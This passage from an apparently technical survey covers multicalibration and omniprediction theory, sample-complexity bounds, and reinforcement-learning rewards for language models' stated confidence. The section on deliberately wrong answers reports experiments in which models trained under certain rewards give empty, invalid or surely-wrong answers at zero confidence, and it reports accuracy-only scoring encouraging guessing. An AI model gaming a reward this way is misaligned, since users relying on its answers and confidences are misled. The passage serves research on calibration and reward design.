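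The theorem extends to other proper losses, including the logarithmic loss. Since multicalibrated models are omnipredictors for convex losses, training on one ordinary loss can in principle guarantee every user with a convex loss a model that does about as well as the best small network.

The main assumption is that training gets close to the lowest expected loss possible for a network of that size. Błasiok and colleagues stress that they do not prove this for the algorithms developers use, and that they allow unlimited data and computation. The model must also be able to represent the correction in step 2. A logistic regression cannot, and the logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated for the population as a whole.

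#### Tests on trained models

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much multicalibration algorithms improve trained models. They ran two algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models of tabular data. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 groups by characteristics such as race, sex and age, and measured the calibration error in the group where it was largest.

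On medical survey data, a simple neural network had a worst-group error of 0.086 after ordinary training. One algorithm reduced this to 0.076, a difference within the noise. The other increased it to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that started out badly calibrated, improved from 0.287 to 0.104. Isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, reduced the Naive Bayes error to 0.122. Neural networks improved clearly on only one of the five tabular datasets, a set of mortgage applications.

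The algorithms helped more with images and text, where one of them reduced the worst-group error in five of six tests. For a model that classified images of tissue, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detected toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it more, to 0.032. These datasets were larger, which makes errors within groups easier to find and correct. The lack of improvement on tabular data is therefore weak evidence that the original models had no such errors. Some of the remaining 0.086 may be sampling noise in small groups, and some may be real error.

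Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, found that ordinary training often leaves large errors. They correct the model with more ordinary training, using squared loss to fit a second model made of shallow decision trees. The second model's inputs are the first model's report for each case and the groups the case belongs to. Earlier multicalibration algorithms instead round the reports repeatedly, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies as one reason those algorithms are hard to use well.

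| Task | Squared loss before | After | Worst-group error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion type | 0.226 | 0.148 | 0.291 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.282 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Age from a photograph | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| Amount of income | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.044 |
| Travel time | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.032 |

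The first models were often far from the lowest attainable loss. The tabular models were linear, and the correction cut the squared loss for skin lesions by a third. These results therefore don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the loss can't be reduced much further.

Jin and colleagues also prove that, apart from rounding, the multicalibration error is at most the square root of the loss that another round of the same correction could remove. In their tests, a second round never reduced the squared loss by more than 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01, but the fitting algorithm may have missed larger reductions. They also describe an artificial case in which the first model contains no information and one round is not enough.

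### Acting on next-token predictions

These theorems and tests assume that new cases resemble the training data. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues drop this assumption in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026). A next-token predictor estimates the probability of each possible next item in a sequence, such as a word, a price movement or a day's demand. Developers usually train it on the logarithmic loss. The paper studies users who choose the action with the lowest expected loss under these probabilities, rather than relying on a language model's stated confidence in an answer. It measures their regret, which is how much more they lose than if they had repeated the best single action throughout the sequence.

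If the model has learned the true distribution and the sequence comes from it, expected regret is at most zero. But for every model, there is some user and some sequence for which the average regret per step does not shrink as the sequence gets longer. For example, if a model always gives a one-third probability that the next bit will be 1, a user who has to guess the bit will always guess 0. If the sequence is all ones, every guess is wrong, and always guessing 1 would have been right.

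Mohri and colleagues repair such a model by tracking the regret a user would have suffered so far. If the regret becomes too high, the repaired model switches to predicting the frequencies observed in the sequence. The user also has to randomize slightly between actions that look almost equally good. On sequences from the original distribution, the switch almost never happens, so the repaired model gives nearly the same probabilities as the original. The two models therefore have nearly the same log loss on ordinary training data, and minimizing that loss does not guarantee getting the safer one.

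For some models that use only a limited number of past items, the repair requires either a longer memory or a substantial change in their predictions.

Mohri and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer. They trained it on sequences of 1,024 bits, in which each bit was 1 with probability one third in the first half and two thirds in the second. To make a robust version, they kept the same loss and added training sequences on which the ordinary model led to high regret. The robust version had low regret on all eight kinds of test sequence. On sequences like the original training data, users of either version beat the best fixed guess by about 0.16 per bit. The robust version's predictions differed from those of two ordinary models by an average of 0.02 and 0.03 per bit, while the two ordinary models differed from each other by 0.016.

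This protection matters little for weather forecasts, but a trader may need it, since other traders can profit from predictable mistakes.

### A direct comparison

Hansen and colleagues and Jin and colleagues measured calibration errors, which don't show how much better any user could have done with another model. A direct test would start with a large model trained on the logarithmic loss. For each threshold θ on a fine grid, the developer would also train a specialist model of the same size on the same data, aiming only for a low threshold loss at θ. On new cases, the developer would then calculate

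gap(θ) = threshold loss of the ordinary model − threshold loss of the specialist for θ.

If each specialist is close to the best model of its size for its threshold, every user whose losses lie between 0 and 1 has an average regret of at most twice the largest gap, compared with any other model of that size. The developer would need to repeat the test within the groups that users serve, because the gap can be small on average but large for a particular clinic's patients. The Walmart test by Gibbs and Tibshirani was similar, but it combined existing forecasts instead of comparing one large model with specialists. If the largest gap were indistinguishable from zero across many tasks, ordinary training would be enough for users with yes-or-no outcomes. A clear gap at some threshold would show how much users with that threshold could gain from a different training method.

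## What the guarantees cost in data and computation

A developer who finds a clear gap at some threshold can aim for a stronger guarantee, but that takes more data, more computation or both. The table shows roughly how many training cases each guarantee needs for an error of ε. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it is better for comparing rows than for planning a study. In the table, d measures the size of the benchmark class, or of the collection of groups or weightings that the guarantee covers. For a finite collection, d is the logarithm of the number of members. For an infinite one, it is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. The VC dimension of linear yes-or-no rules is the number of features plus one.

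| Guarantee | Cases needed | With d = 1, ε = 0.01 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-lowest value of one loss | d/ε² | 10,000 | Ordinary training |
| Omniprediction for proper losses | d/ε² | 10,000 | One model per threshold, then a way to combine them |
| Calibration with multiaccuracy, randomized reports | d/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 | Grows with the number of weightings |
| Calibration with multiaccuracy, fixed reports | d/ε² + d^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 200,000 | Can be exponential |
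| Multicalibration | d/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 | Grows with the number of groups |
| Full calibration, k classes | Exponential in k | – | Infeasible for large k |
| Decision calibration, k classes | Polynomial in k | – | Probably infeasible without approximation |

The first two rows are the same. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classical result that no method can guarantee an error below order √(d/n) for accuracy, which is a proper loss. Their two omniprediction methods match that rate for all bounded proper losses at once, up to logarithmic factors. The same n cases can be used to test every threshold, and testing many instead of one adds only a logarithmic factor.

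The errors in the first two rows are regrets, and those in the next three are errors in the reports. These can be compared because an omnipredictor's regret is at most the sum of its calibration error and its multiaccuracy error, for suitable weightings.

### Why calibration and multiaccuracy conflict

A developer needs many cases with a report of 30% to check whether the event happens in 30% of them, so low calibration error requires few distinct reports. Multiaccuracy requires more distinct reports, because merging cases with different probabilities leaves errors that show up under some weightings. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, because of this conflict, no method can guarantee a combined error below a constant times n^(−2/5), even when the only weighting is a single feature x.

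A simple example gives the same exponent. Suppose x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true probability of an event rises linearly with x from 25% to 75%. The developer divides this range of x into m equal bins and reports the event's frequency in each.

- Each bin contains n/m cases, so its frequency is off by an amount proportional to √(m/n). More bins make this worse.
- All cases in a bin get the same report, although their probabilities rise with x. Weighted by x, the resulting errors average 1/(24m²). Fewer bins make this worse.

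The two errors balance when m is proportional to n^(1/5), and both are then proportional to n^(−2/5).

Omniprediction avoids the conflict because users only need reports on the correct side of their thresholds. Its error can shrink as n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 cases at that rate and 100,000 at the slower rate. But constants can matter as much as exponents. In the binned example, three bins and about 4,500 cases would bring both errors to about 0.01 or less.

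Gibbs and Tibshirani proved the lower bound only for models that always give the same prediction for the same features. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) extends it to randomized models and gives a method that matches it, so calibration with multiaccuracy needs on the order of ε^(−5/2) cases.

### The price of multicalibration

Multicalibration has a higher lower bound. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that every method needs on the order of 1/ε³ cases, even if its reports are random, and that a method with random reports can succeed with that many. In its hardest example, the true probability rises in about 1/ε steps, and a small set of overlapping groups forces the model to learn nearly every step. Estimating one step to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, so the total is about 1/ε³. Calibration alone takes only 1/ε² cases, because a constant forecast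 of the base rate is calibrated.

The lower bound assumes that the number of groups grows, at least slowly, as ε shrinks. A fixed number g of groups divides the population into at most 2^g cells, and reporting the frequency in each cell takes about 2^g/ε² cases. For an error of ε = 0.01, this is fewer than 1/ε³ cases only if there are six groups or fewer.

A model that reports several linked numbers, or levels, needs more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a method that needs on the order of ε^(−(k+2)) cases, where k is the number of levels, so each extra level multiplies the number of cases needed by 1/ε.

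Algorithms that achieve the ε^(−3) rate go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms that can use the class only by calling a training routine that finds its best-fitting member. About d/ε³ cases are enough for such an algorithm, whereas earlier ones of this kind needed ε^(−7) or more. When d is at least about 1/ε, no such algorithm can manage with far fewer cases if it makes a reasonable number of calls. If d is 100 and ε is 0.01, an algorithm of this kind needs about 100 million cases, compared with 2 million for one that can go through the whole class.

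Checking someone else's model can be harder than training one. Okoroafor proves that for some classes with very fast training routines, even approximating a given model's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist. Okoroafor's method for closely estimating the error calls the training routine 2^m times for a model with m distinct reports, which is about 1,000 calls for ten reports and far too many for a hundred. A regulator could instead estimate swap multicalibration error, a stricter measure that uses the worst group for each report separately. This takes only two calls per report but needs more data.

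### Forecasting one round at a time

The data and computation requirements change when a forecaster must make a prediction before each outcome and the outcomes need not follow any pattern. In this setting, errors add up over T rounds. The next table again omits constants and covers yes-or-no outcomes.

| Quantity | Total after T rounds | Average per round when T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret against the base rate, every bounded proper loss (U-calibration) | √T | 0.010 |
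| Swap regret, every user with bounded losses | √T·log T | 0.092 |
| Calibration error, best explicit upper bound | T^0.66294 | 0.045 |
| Calibration error, lower bound for any forecaster | T^0.54389 | 0.015 |

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can keep total calibration error over T rounds to order T^(2/3). Nobody improved the exponent until 2025, when Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.66294. The improvement matters only for theory because, ignoring constants, the new bound would take about 10^81 rounds to fall to half the old one.

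Dagan and colleagues showed that a better forecaster exists but did not give an efficient way to compute its forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as T^(7/2)·log T, which is on the order of 10^15 steps for 10,000 forecasts.

Hu and Wu keep every user's swap regret near √T, which is below the lower bound for calibration error. This is possible because a user with one threshold loses only from errors near that threshold. A user's swap regret is at most twice the calibration error, so the 1998 result already limits it to order T^(2/3). Because of its logarithmic factor, Hu and Wu's √T·log T bound is smaller than T^(2/3) only after about 24 million rounds, ignoring constants. A daily forecaster therefore cannot choose between these methods by comparing their exponents.

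Users with smooth losses, such as the Brier loss, can get regret of order log T instead of √T. Frongillo and colleagues guarantee this while keeping regret near √T for all other bounded proper losses. Smooth calibration error, which is measured with tests that vary only gradually with the report, also grows as √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can improve on this rate.

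### Many possible outcomes

If a model reports probabilities in steps of 10%, it has 8,008 possible reports for seven diseases and about 20 million for twenty. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that even distinguishing a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated can require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

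Decision calibration needs much less data, but searching for the worst division of the reports is as hard as agnostic learning of halfspaces, which means finding a straight boundary that separates two kinds of points nearly as well as possible when no boundary separates them perfectly. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time. The search is this hard even with only two actions, because dividing the reports between them already requires finding such a boundary. Gopalan and colleagues also point out that the main theorem of Zhao and colleagues bounds the data their method needs but not its running time.

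As a substitute, Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration. It requires that, for every set of labels, the total predicted probability be close to the prediction of some calibrated yes-or-no model. For example, a user who wants to know whether an image shows an animal would add up the probabilities of all the animal labels. This requirement is easier to check because it replaces sharp cut-offs with gradual ones. With k labels and a tolerance of α, the check takes data and time of order k^(O(1/α)). This is polynomial in k for a fixed tolerance, but with 1,000 labels and a tolerance of 0.1, it comes to 10^30 even if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1. A weaker version has an exponent of order log(1/α), but it does not ensure closeness to a calibrated model for every set of labels. Even closeness may not help a user with a sharp threshold, as in the earlier example of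 reports of 74.9% and 75.1%.

Tang and colleagues instead assume that users respond smoothly, as does *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025), so developers have to decide whether this assumption fits their users.

The number of outcomes matters even more in sequential forecasting. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) obtains a calibration error of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) over T rounds, where d is here the dimension of the forecast. For the probabilities of seven diseases, d is six because the probabilities add up to one. Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.1 then takes 100 million rounds. U-calibration with K outcomes has a regret of order √(KT), so an average regret of 0.1 takes only about 700 rounds when K = 7.

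*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a method whose number of rounds is polynomial in the number of outcomes for a fixed error ε. It also proves that when there are many outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with some power of 1/ε, so no algorithm can achieve accurate full calibration in few rounds. Omniprediction is more promising, and Farina and Perdomo show how to turn a sequential learning algorithm for the benchmark class into an efficient omnipredictor for many outcomes.

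### Random reports and fixed ones

The first methods to reach the best rates produced random reports because researchers built them from sequential algorithms, which produce a new model after each training case. For a new patient, the finished system picks one of these models at random, and that model's report may also be random.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that this makes it harder to conduct audits, reproduce results and make later decisions. For instance, an auditor who repeats a query may not get the same answer.

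Making the random choices once and storing them can destroy calibration. In an example from Noarov and Roth, half of all cases are of type A, for which the event never happens, and half are of type B, for which it always does. For type A, the model reports 1/3 with probability 2/3 and reports 2/3 the rest of the time. For type B, the probabilities are reversed. The model is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in 1/3 of the cases where it reports 1/3 and in 2/3 of the cases where it reports 2/3. But if the developer picks one of these reports for each type and always uses it, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

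Fixing the reports in advance works when every type of case is rare, because the errors average out. When a type is common, the developer can estimate its frequency directly. Types of intermediate frequency are harder to handle. Noarov and Roth set a range around each type's observed frequency and allow random reports only near that range. The range narrows as the type appears more often in the training data. Fixing the reports afterwards then adds little error.

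Fixed models can now be trained with on the order of ε^(−3) cases for multicalibration and ε^(−2) for omniprediction, the same as the best randomized models. The best earlier rates for fixed models were about ε^(−6) and ε^(−10), respectively. The 2025 ensembling method of Gibbs and Tibshirani had already reached ε^(−2), but only for proper losses.

Lu and colleagues found that random reports do reduce the data needed for calibration with multiaccuracy. Their method rounds an estimate of 34% to 30% six times out of ten and to 40% otherwise. The average report remains 34%, so rounding does not affect multiaccuracy. Cases reported as 40% have estimates on both sides of 40%, and their errors nearly cancel on a well-chosen grid. With fixed reports, the data requirement rises from ε^(−5/2) to at least ε^(−8/3). For an error of ε = 0.01, that is about twice as much data, which many developers would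 accept to give identical patients identical reports. However, a direct implementation of the fixed-report method that achieves the higher rate can take exponential time.

### Tests on simulated data and Walmart sales

The third method in the Walmart test was an older algorithm that alternately corrects calibration and multiaccuracy. Gibbs and Tibshirani also compared it with the game and the ensembling method on simulated data. In both tests, they measured each model's largest regret against models chosen separately for each threshold.

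The simulation with a three-valued feature used the single-threshold models trained on 500 cases and was repeated with 40 sets of training data. The ranking was the same as in the Walmart test, and the older algorithm had the largest regret at every sample size.

For the Walmart test, Gibbs and Tibshirani used 500 product-store pairs from day 7 to choose the best entrant for each threshold, combined these forecasts using data from day 14, and tested the result on data from day 21. With 16 thresholds, the game had almost no regret after only 25 cases. They suggest this is because the game starts from a reasonable mixture of the available forecasts before using any data.

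These results agree with the theory but do not confirm the exponents. The older algorithm is not the best possible method for calibration with multiaccuracy, so some of its regret may come from its design. The researchers also departed from the theory to get good results, reusing all the data at every step. Splitting the data as the proofs require would have left the older algorithm only a few cases per correction. Ensembling was the easiest to tune because it always did best with its tolerance set to zero, while the game needed a learning rate that a developer might have to set aside extra data to find.

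### Which costs matter in practice

With 10,000 cases and d = 1, the rates give errors of about 0.01 for omniprediction, 0.025 for calibration with multiaccuracy and 0.046 for multicalibration. These differences matter when the class is small, as with the 43 sales forecasters, where d is about 4. For linear rules with 99 features, d is 100, and the term √(d/n) that all three guarantees share is already 0.1. A smaller benchmark class or more data would then reduce the error more than switching to a weaker guarantee.

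For large classes, computation is often a tighter limit than data. Omniprediction by ensembling starts with the best model for each threshold, and for linear rules, finding these models is again the problem of learning halfspaces. Gibbs and Tibshirani could solve it exactly in their simulation because the data had only one feature and 500 cases. A developer with a neural network would have to train on a smoother loss instead, and the omnipredictor's guarantee would hold only against the models that this training found.

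## Language models that state their confidence

When a language model answers a question and reports 80% confidence, the outcome y is whether the answer is correct. The model chooses the answer, so it affects the probability it has to report, whereas a weather model cannot influence the event it predicts. Users differ in how bad a wrong answer would be for them. Someone doing a quiz at home may be happy to use an answer that is 40% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want 99%. Both need the best answer the model can give and a confidence that matches that answer's chance of being right.

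Developers first train a language model to predict text under the logarithmic loss, which is strictly proper, but this training alone does not make the model state its confidence to users. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can do well under this loss by spreading its probability over the whole year. But a user who asks for the birthday gets one date drawn from that spread, which is almost certainly wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

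### Why rewarding accuracy encourages guessing

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer that is right with probability p then gets an average reward of p, whatever confidence the model states, so this reward cannot correct a wrong confidence. "I don't know" always gets 0, so even a wild guess has a higher average reward.

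Most benchmarks use the same scoring. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if a point were subtracted for each wrong answer, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

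In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the standard reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time, but nearly all its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%.

### Averaging over users' thresholds

Suppose a user will rely on an answer only if it is at least t likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues proposed a score with that threshold built in: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer that is right with probability p earns an average of

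p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this score as a training reward. They drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The trained model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, refused at about the same rate at every threshold. It also refused too often at a threshold of zero, where refusing can never help.

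In the method that worked, the model states a confidence q, and a fixed rule shows the answer only to users whose threshold t is at most q. Wu and colleagues also rescale the rewards to keep them finite. A shown answer earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, while a withheld answer earns 2t − 1. Showing an answer that has probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so the best cut-off is still t.

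Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A share q of the users see the answer, and each contributes 2c − 1. Integrating 2t − 1 over the remaining thresholds, from q to 1, gives q − q². The average reward is therefore

q·(2c − 1) + (q − q²) = 2cq − q² = c − (c − q)².

The last step works because c² equals c. The result is correctness minus the Brier loss, which is built from threshold losses like any other proper loss. Damani and colleagues had already used the same reward, which they obtained by simply adding the two terms.

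The rescaling affects the result. If the developer averages the original scores over the same thresholds, a correct answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + log(1 − q), so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this reward the Brier-log hybrid. The developer therefore has to make assumptions about both how many users are at each threshold and how much they have at stake.

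### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A model that chooses its own answers can achieve perfect calibration by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The reward has to discourage this. The table shows the average reward when the model states its confidence honestly.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus log loss | Brier-log hybrid |
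|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

With the Brier loss, a model that honestly states its confidence p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This always rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic loss, a surely wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0, which is more than the expected reward for any answer less than about 65% likely to be right. For example, an answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

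Damani and colleagues derive the general condition that, at every stated confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The logarithmic loss violates this when the stated confidence is near zero, because the loss on a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Increasing the reward for correctness reduces the problem but never removes it. If a correct answer earns 5 points instead of 1, the model still does better to abandon answers that are less than about 2% likely to be right.

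When the loss is bounded, a large enough reward for correctness always satisfies the condition, but giving the loss too much weight violates it. If the developer doubles the Brier loss and leaves the reward for correctness at 1, the expected reward for honestly reporting a confidence of p is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. Some unbounded losses also satisfy the condition. The Brier-log hybrid penalizes confident mistakes without limit, but a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

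### Results of training on confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often be uncertain. They tested on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other data sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Calibration error here is the ECE, and the last two columns are averages over the six other data sets.

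| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
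| Brier loss only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

Adding the Brier loss barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA. In models trained on mathematics problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with it and 72.9% without it. The second model did equally well on mathematics. Results also varied between base models. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

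A low calibration error is little evidence of how useful the confidences are, as with the constant forecast of rain. Always stating 62.1% would have given a Brier loss of 0.235. The trained model's loss was 0.21, so its confidences were only slightly more informative than that constant. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

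As predicted, the model trained without a reward for correctness (the last row of the table) gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues also produced this failure with correctness minus log loss, in an artificial task where the model had to predict which of five possible draws would come next and could give an invalid answer. It gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the version trained with the Brier loss got 34.4% right. They saw no sign of this failure on HotpotQA, but Tan and colleagues found that models selectively gave up on questions in realistic data when the reward favored it. Models were less prone to this under rewards that met the condition.

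Tan and colleagues also classified safe rewards by whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Suppose an answer is 50% likely to be right. Under the Brier loss, stating 30% or 70% instead of 50% raises the expected loss by 0.04. Under the hybrid, stating 30% raises it by 0.03 and stating 70% raises it by 0.06. On HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems, the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. A model trained on the hybrid would therefore suit users who mainly want to avoid overconfidence.

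Developers can also train stated confidence without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens 0 to 100 when it is about to state a percentage. If q_i is the probability of token i, and y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the loss is the sum of q_i·(y − i/100)² over these tokens. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to the answer's true chance of being right. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, always stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while choosing between 60% and 80% by a coin toss gives 0.22. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and measured calibration error there and on four other data sets.

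| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Average of all five before | Average of all five after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The Qwen model remained badly calibrated, although Damani and colleagues reached a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA starting from the base version of the same model. The two studies used different prompts and training data, so the difference may not be due to the method.

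Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improves when users with evenly spread thresholds see only the answers that meet their own threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 for their small model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio was multiplied by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each increase is relative to the same model's ratio when it withholds nothing, so the larger increase does not mean that the small model would give a user more correct answers than GPT-5.

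### Stating the stakes in the question

A user or a program can compare the stated confidence with a threshold, but developers often want the model to do this itself. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in each question of existing benchmarks. The benchmark would then reward a model for guessing when there is no penalty and for abstaining when the penalty is high.

One test of the idea used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It included a simple check that asks a model the same question twice and withholds the answer if the two responses disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. But when the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a mistake, the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models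 scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to train this ability into Qwen3-14B. At a threshold of t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a mistake −t and an abstention 0. They tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in the reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over these two thresholds.

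| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA questions answered | Share of those wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Model's own calibrated confidence as a filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Separately trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

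The selector is a copy of the model that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA to judge whether an answer is correct. It gave the best results on both data sets, but always abstaining would have been better on NQ-Open. The differences between the reinforcement-learning variants were within the noise. In the best variant, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only about 2 percentage points when the threshold rose from 65% to 85%.

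Terven and colleagues note that their algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount and doesn't affect training. The automatic grading was strict. A review of 150 responses found 40 right answers that it had marked wrong, but correcting those grades hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

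A model may also be able to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert for a stated score penalty. Under the largest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert earned at most −0.5 points, while answering alone earned 0 or 1. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked for help more than half the time under that penalty.

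All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they barely responded to the terms on offer. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the rate of asking changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. Maximizing the expected score would have raised it by 42 to 72 points. The models could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work out the better action from accuracies and costs, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time.

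Fine-tuning reduced the models' regret, measured against the action with the higher expected score, by 59% to 87%, but made them less consistent between conditions in which consulting had the same expected score. A simple formula outside the model made better decisions than the models did before fine-tuning, scoring 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question in a test with a real expert model. However, a formula that used each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one that used its confidence in each question, so the gain came from doing the arithmetic correctly and not from the confidences.

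### Which mistake it would be

A model that reports only its probability of being correct treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a model considers it 60% likely that an elevator can hold ten people and 40% likely that it can hold only six. Its best answer under any of the safe rewards is "ten", with 60% confidence. A building manager who considers overloading much worse than an extra trip should plan for six, but cannot work this out from the answer and its confidence. Zhao and colleagues showed that, for classifiers, calibrating the confidence in the top answer covers only users who either accept that answer or abstain for a fixed loss.

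The model could instead give a probability for each possible answer, but Damani and colleagues note that listing every possible answer to an open question is usually impractical. They also checked whether a model's confidences in competing answers to the same question were consistent. After training with the Brier loss, these confidences summed to nearly 1 on HotpotQA, but on other data the sum often exceeded 1, which is inconsistent when only one answer can be right.

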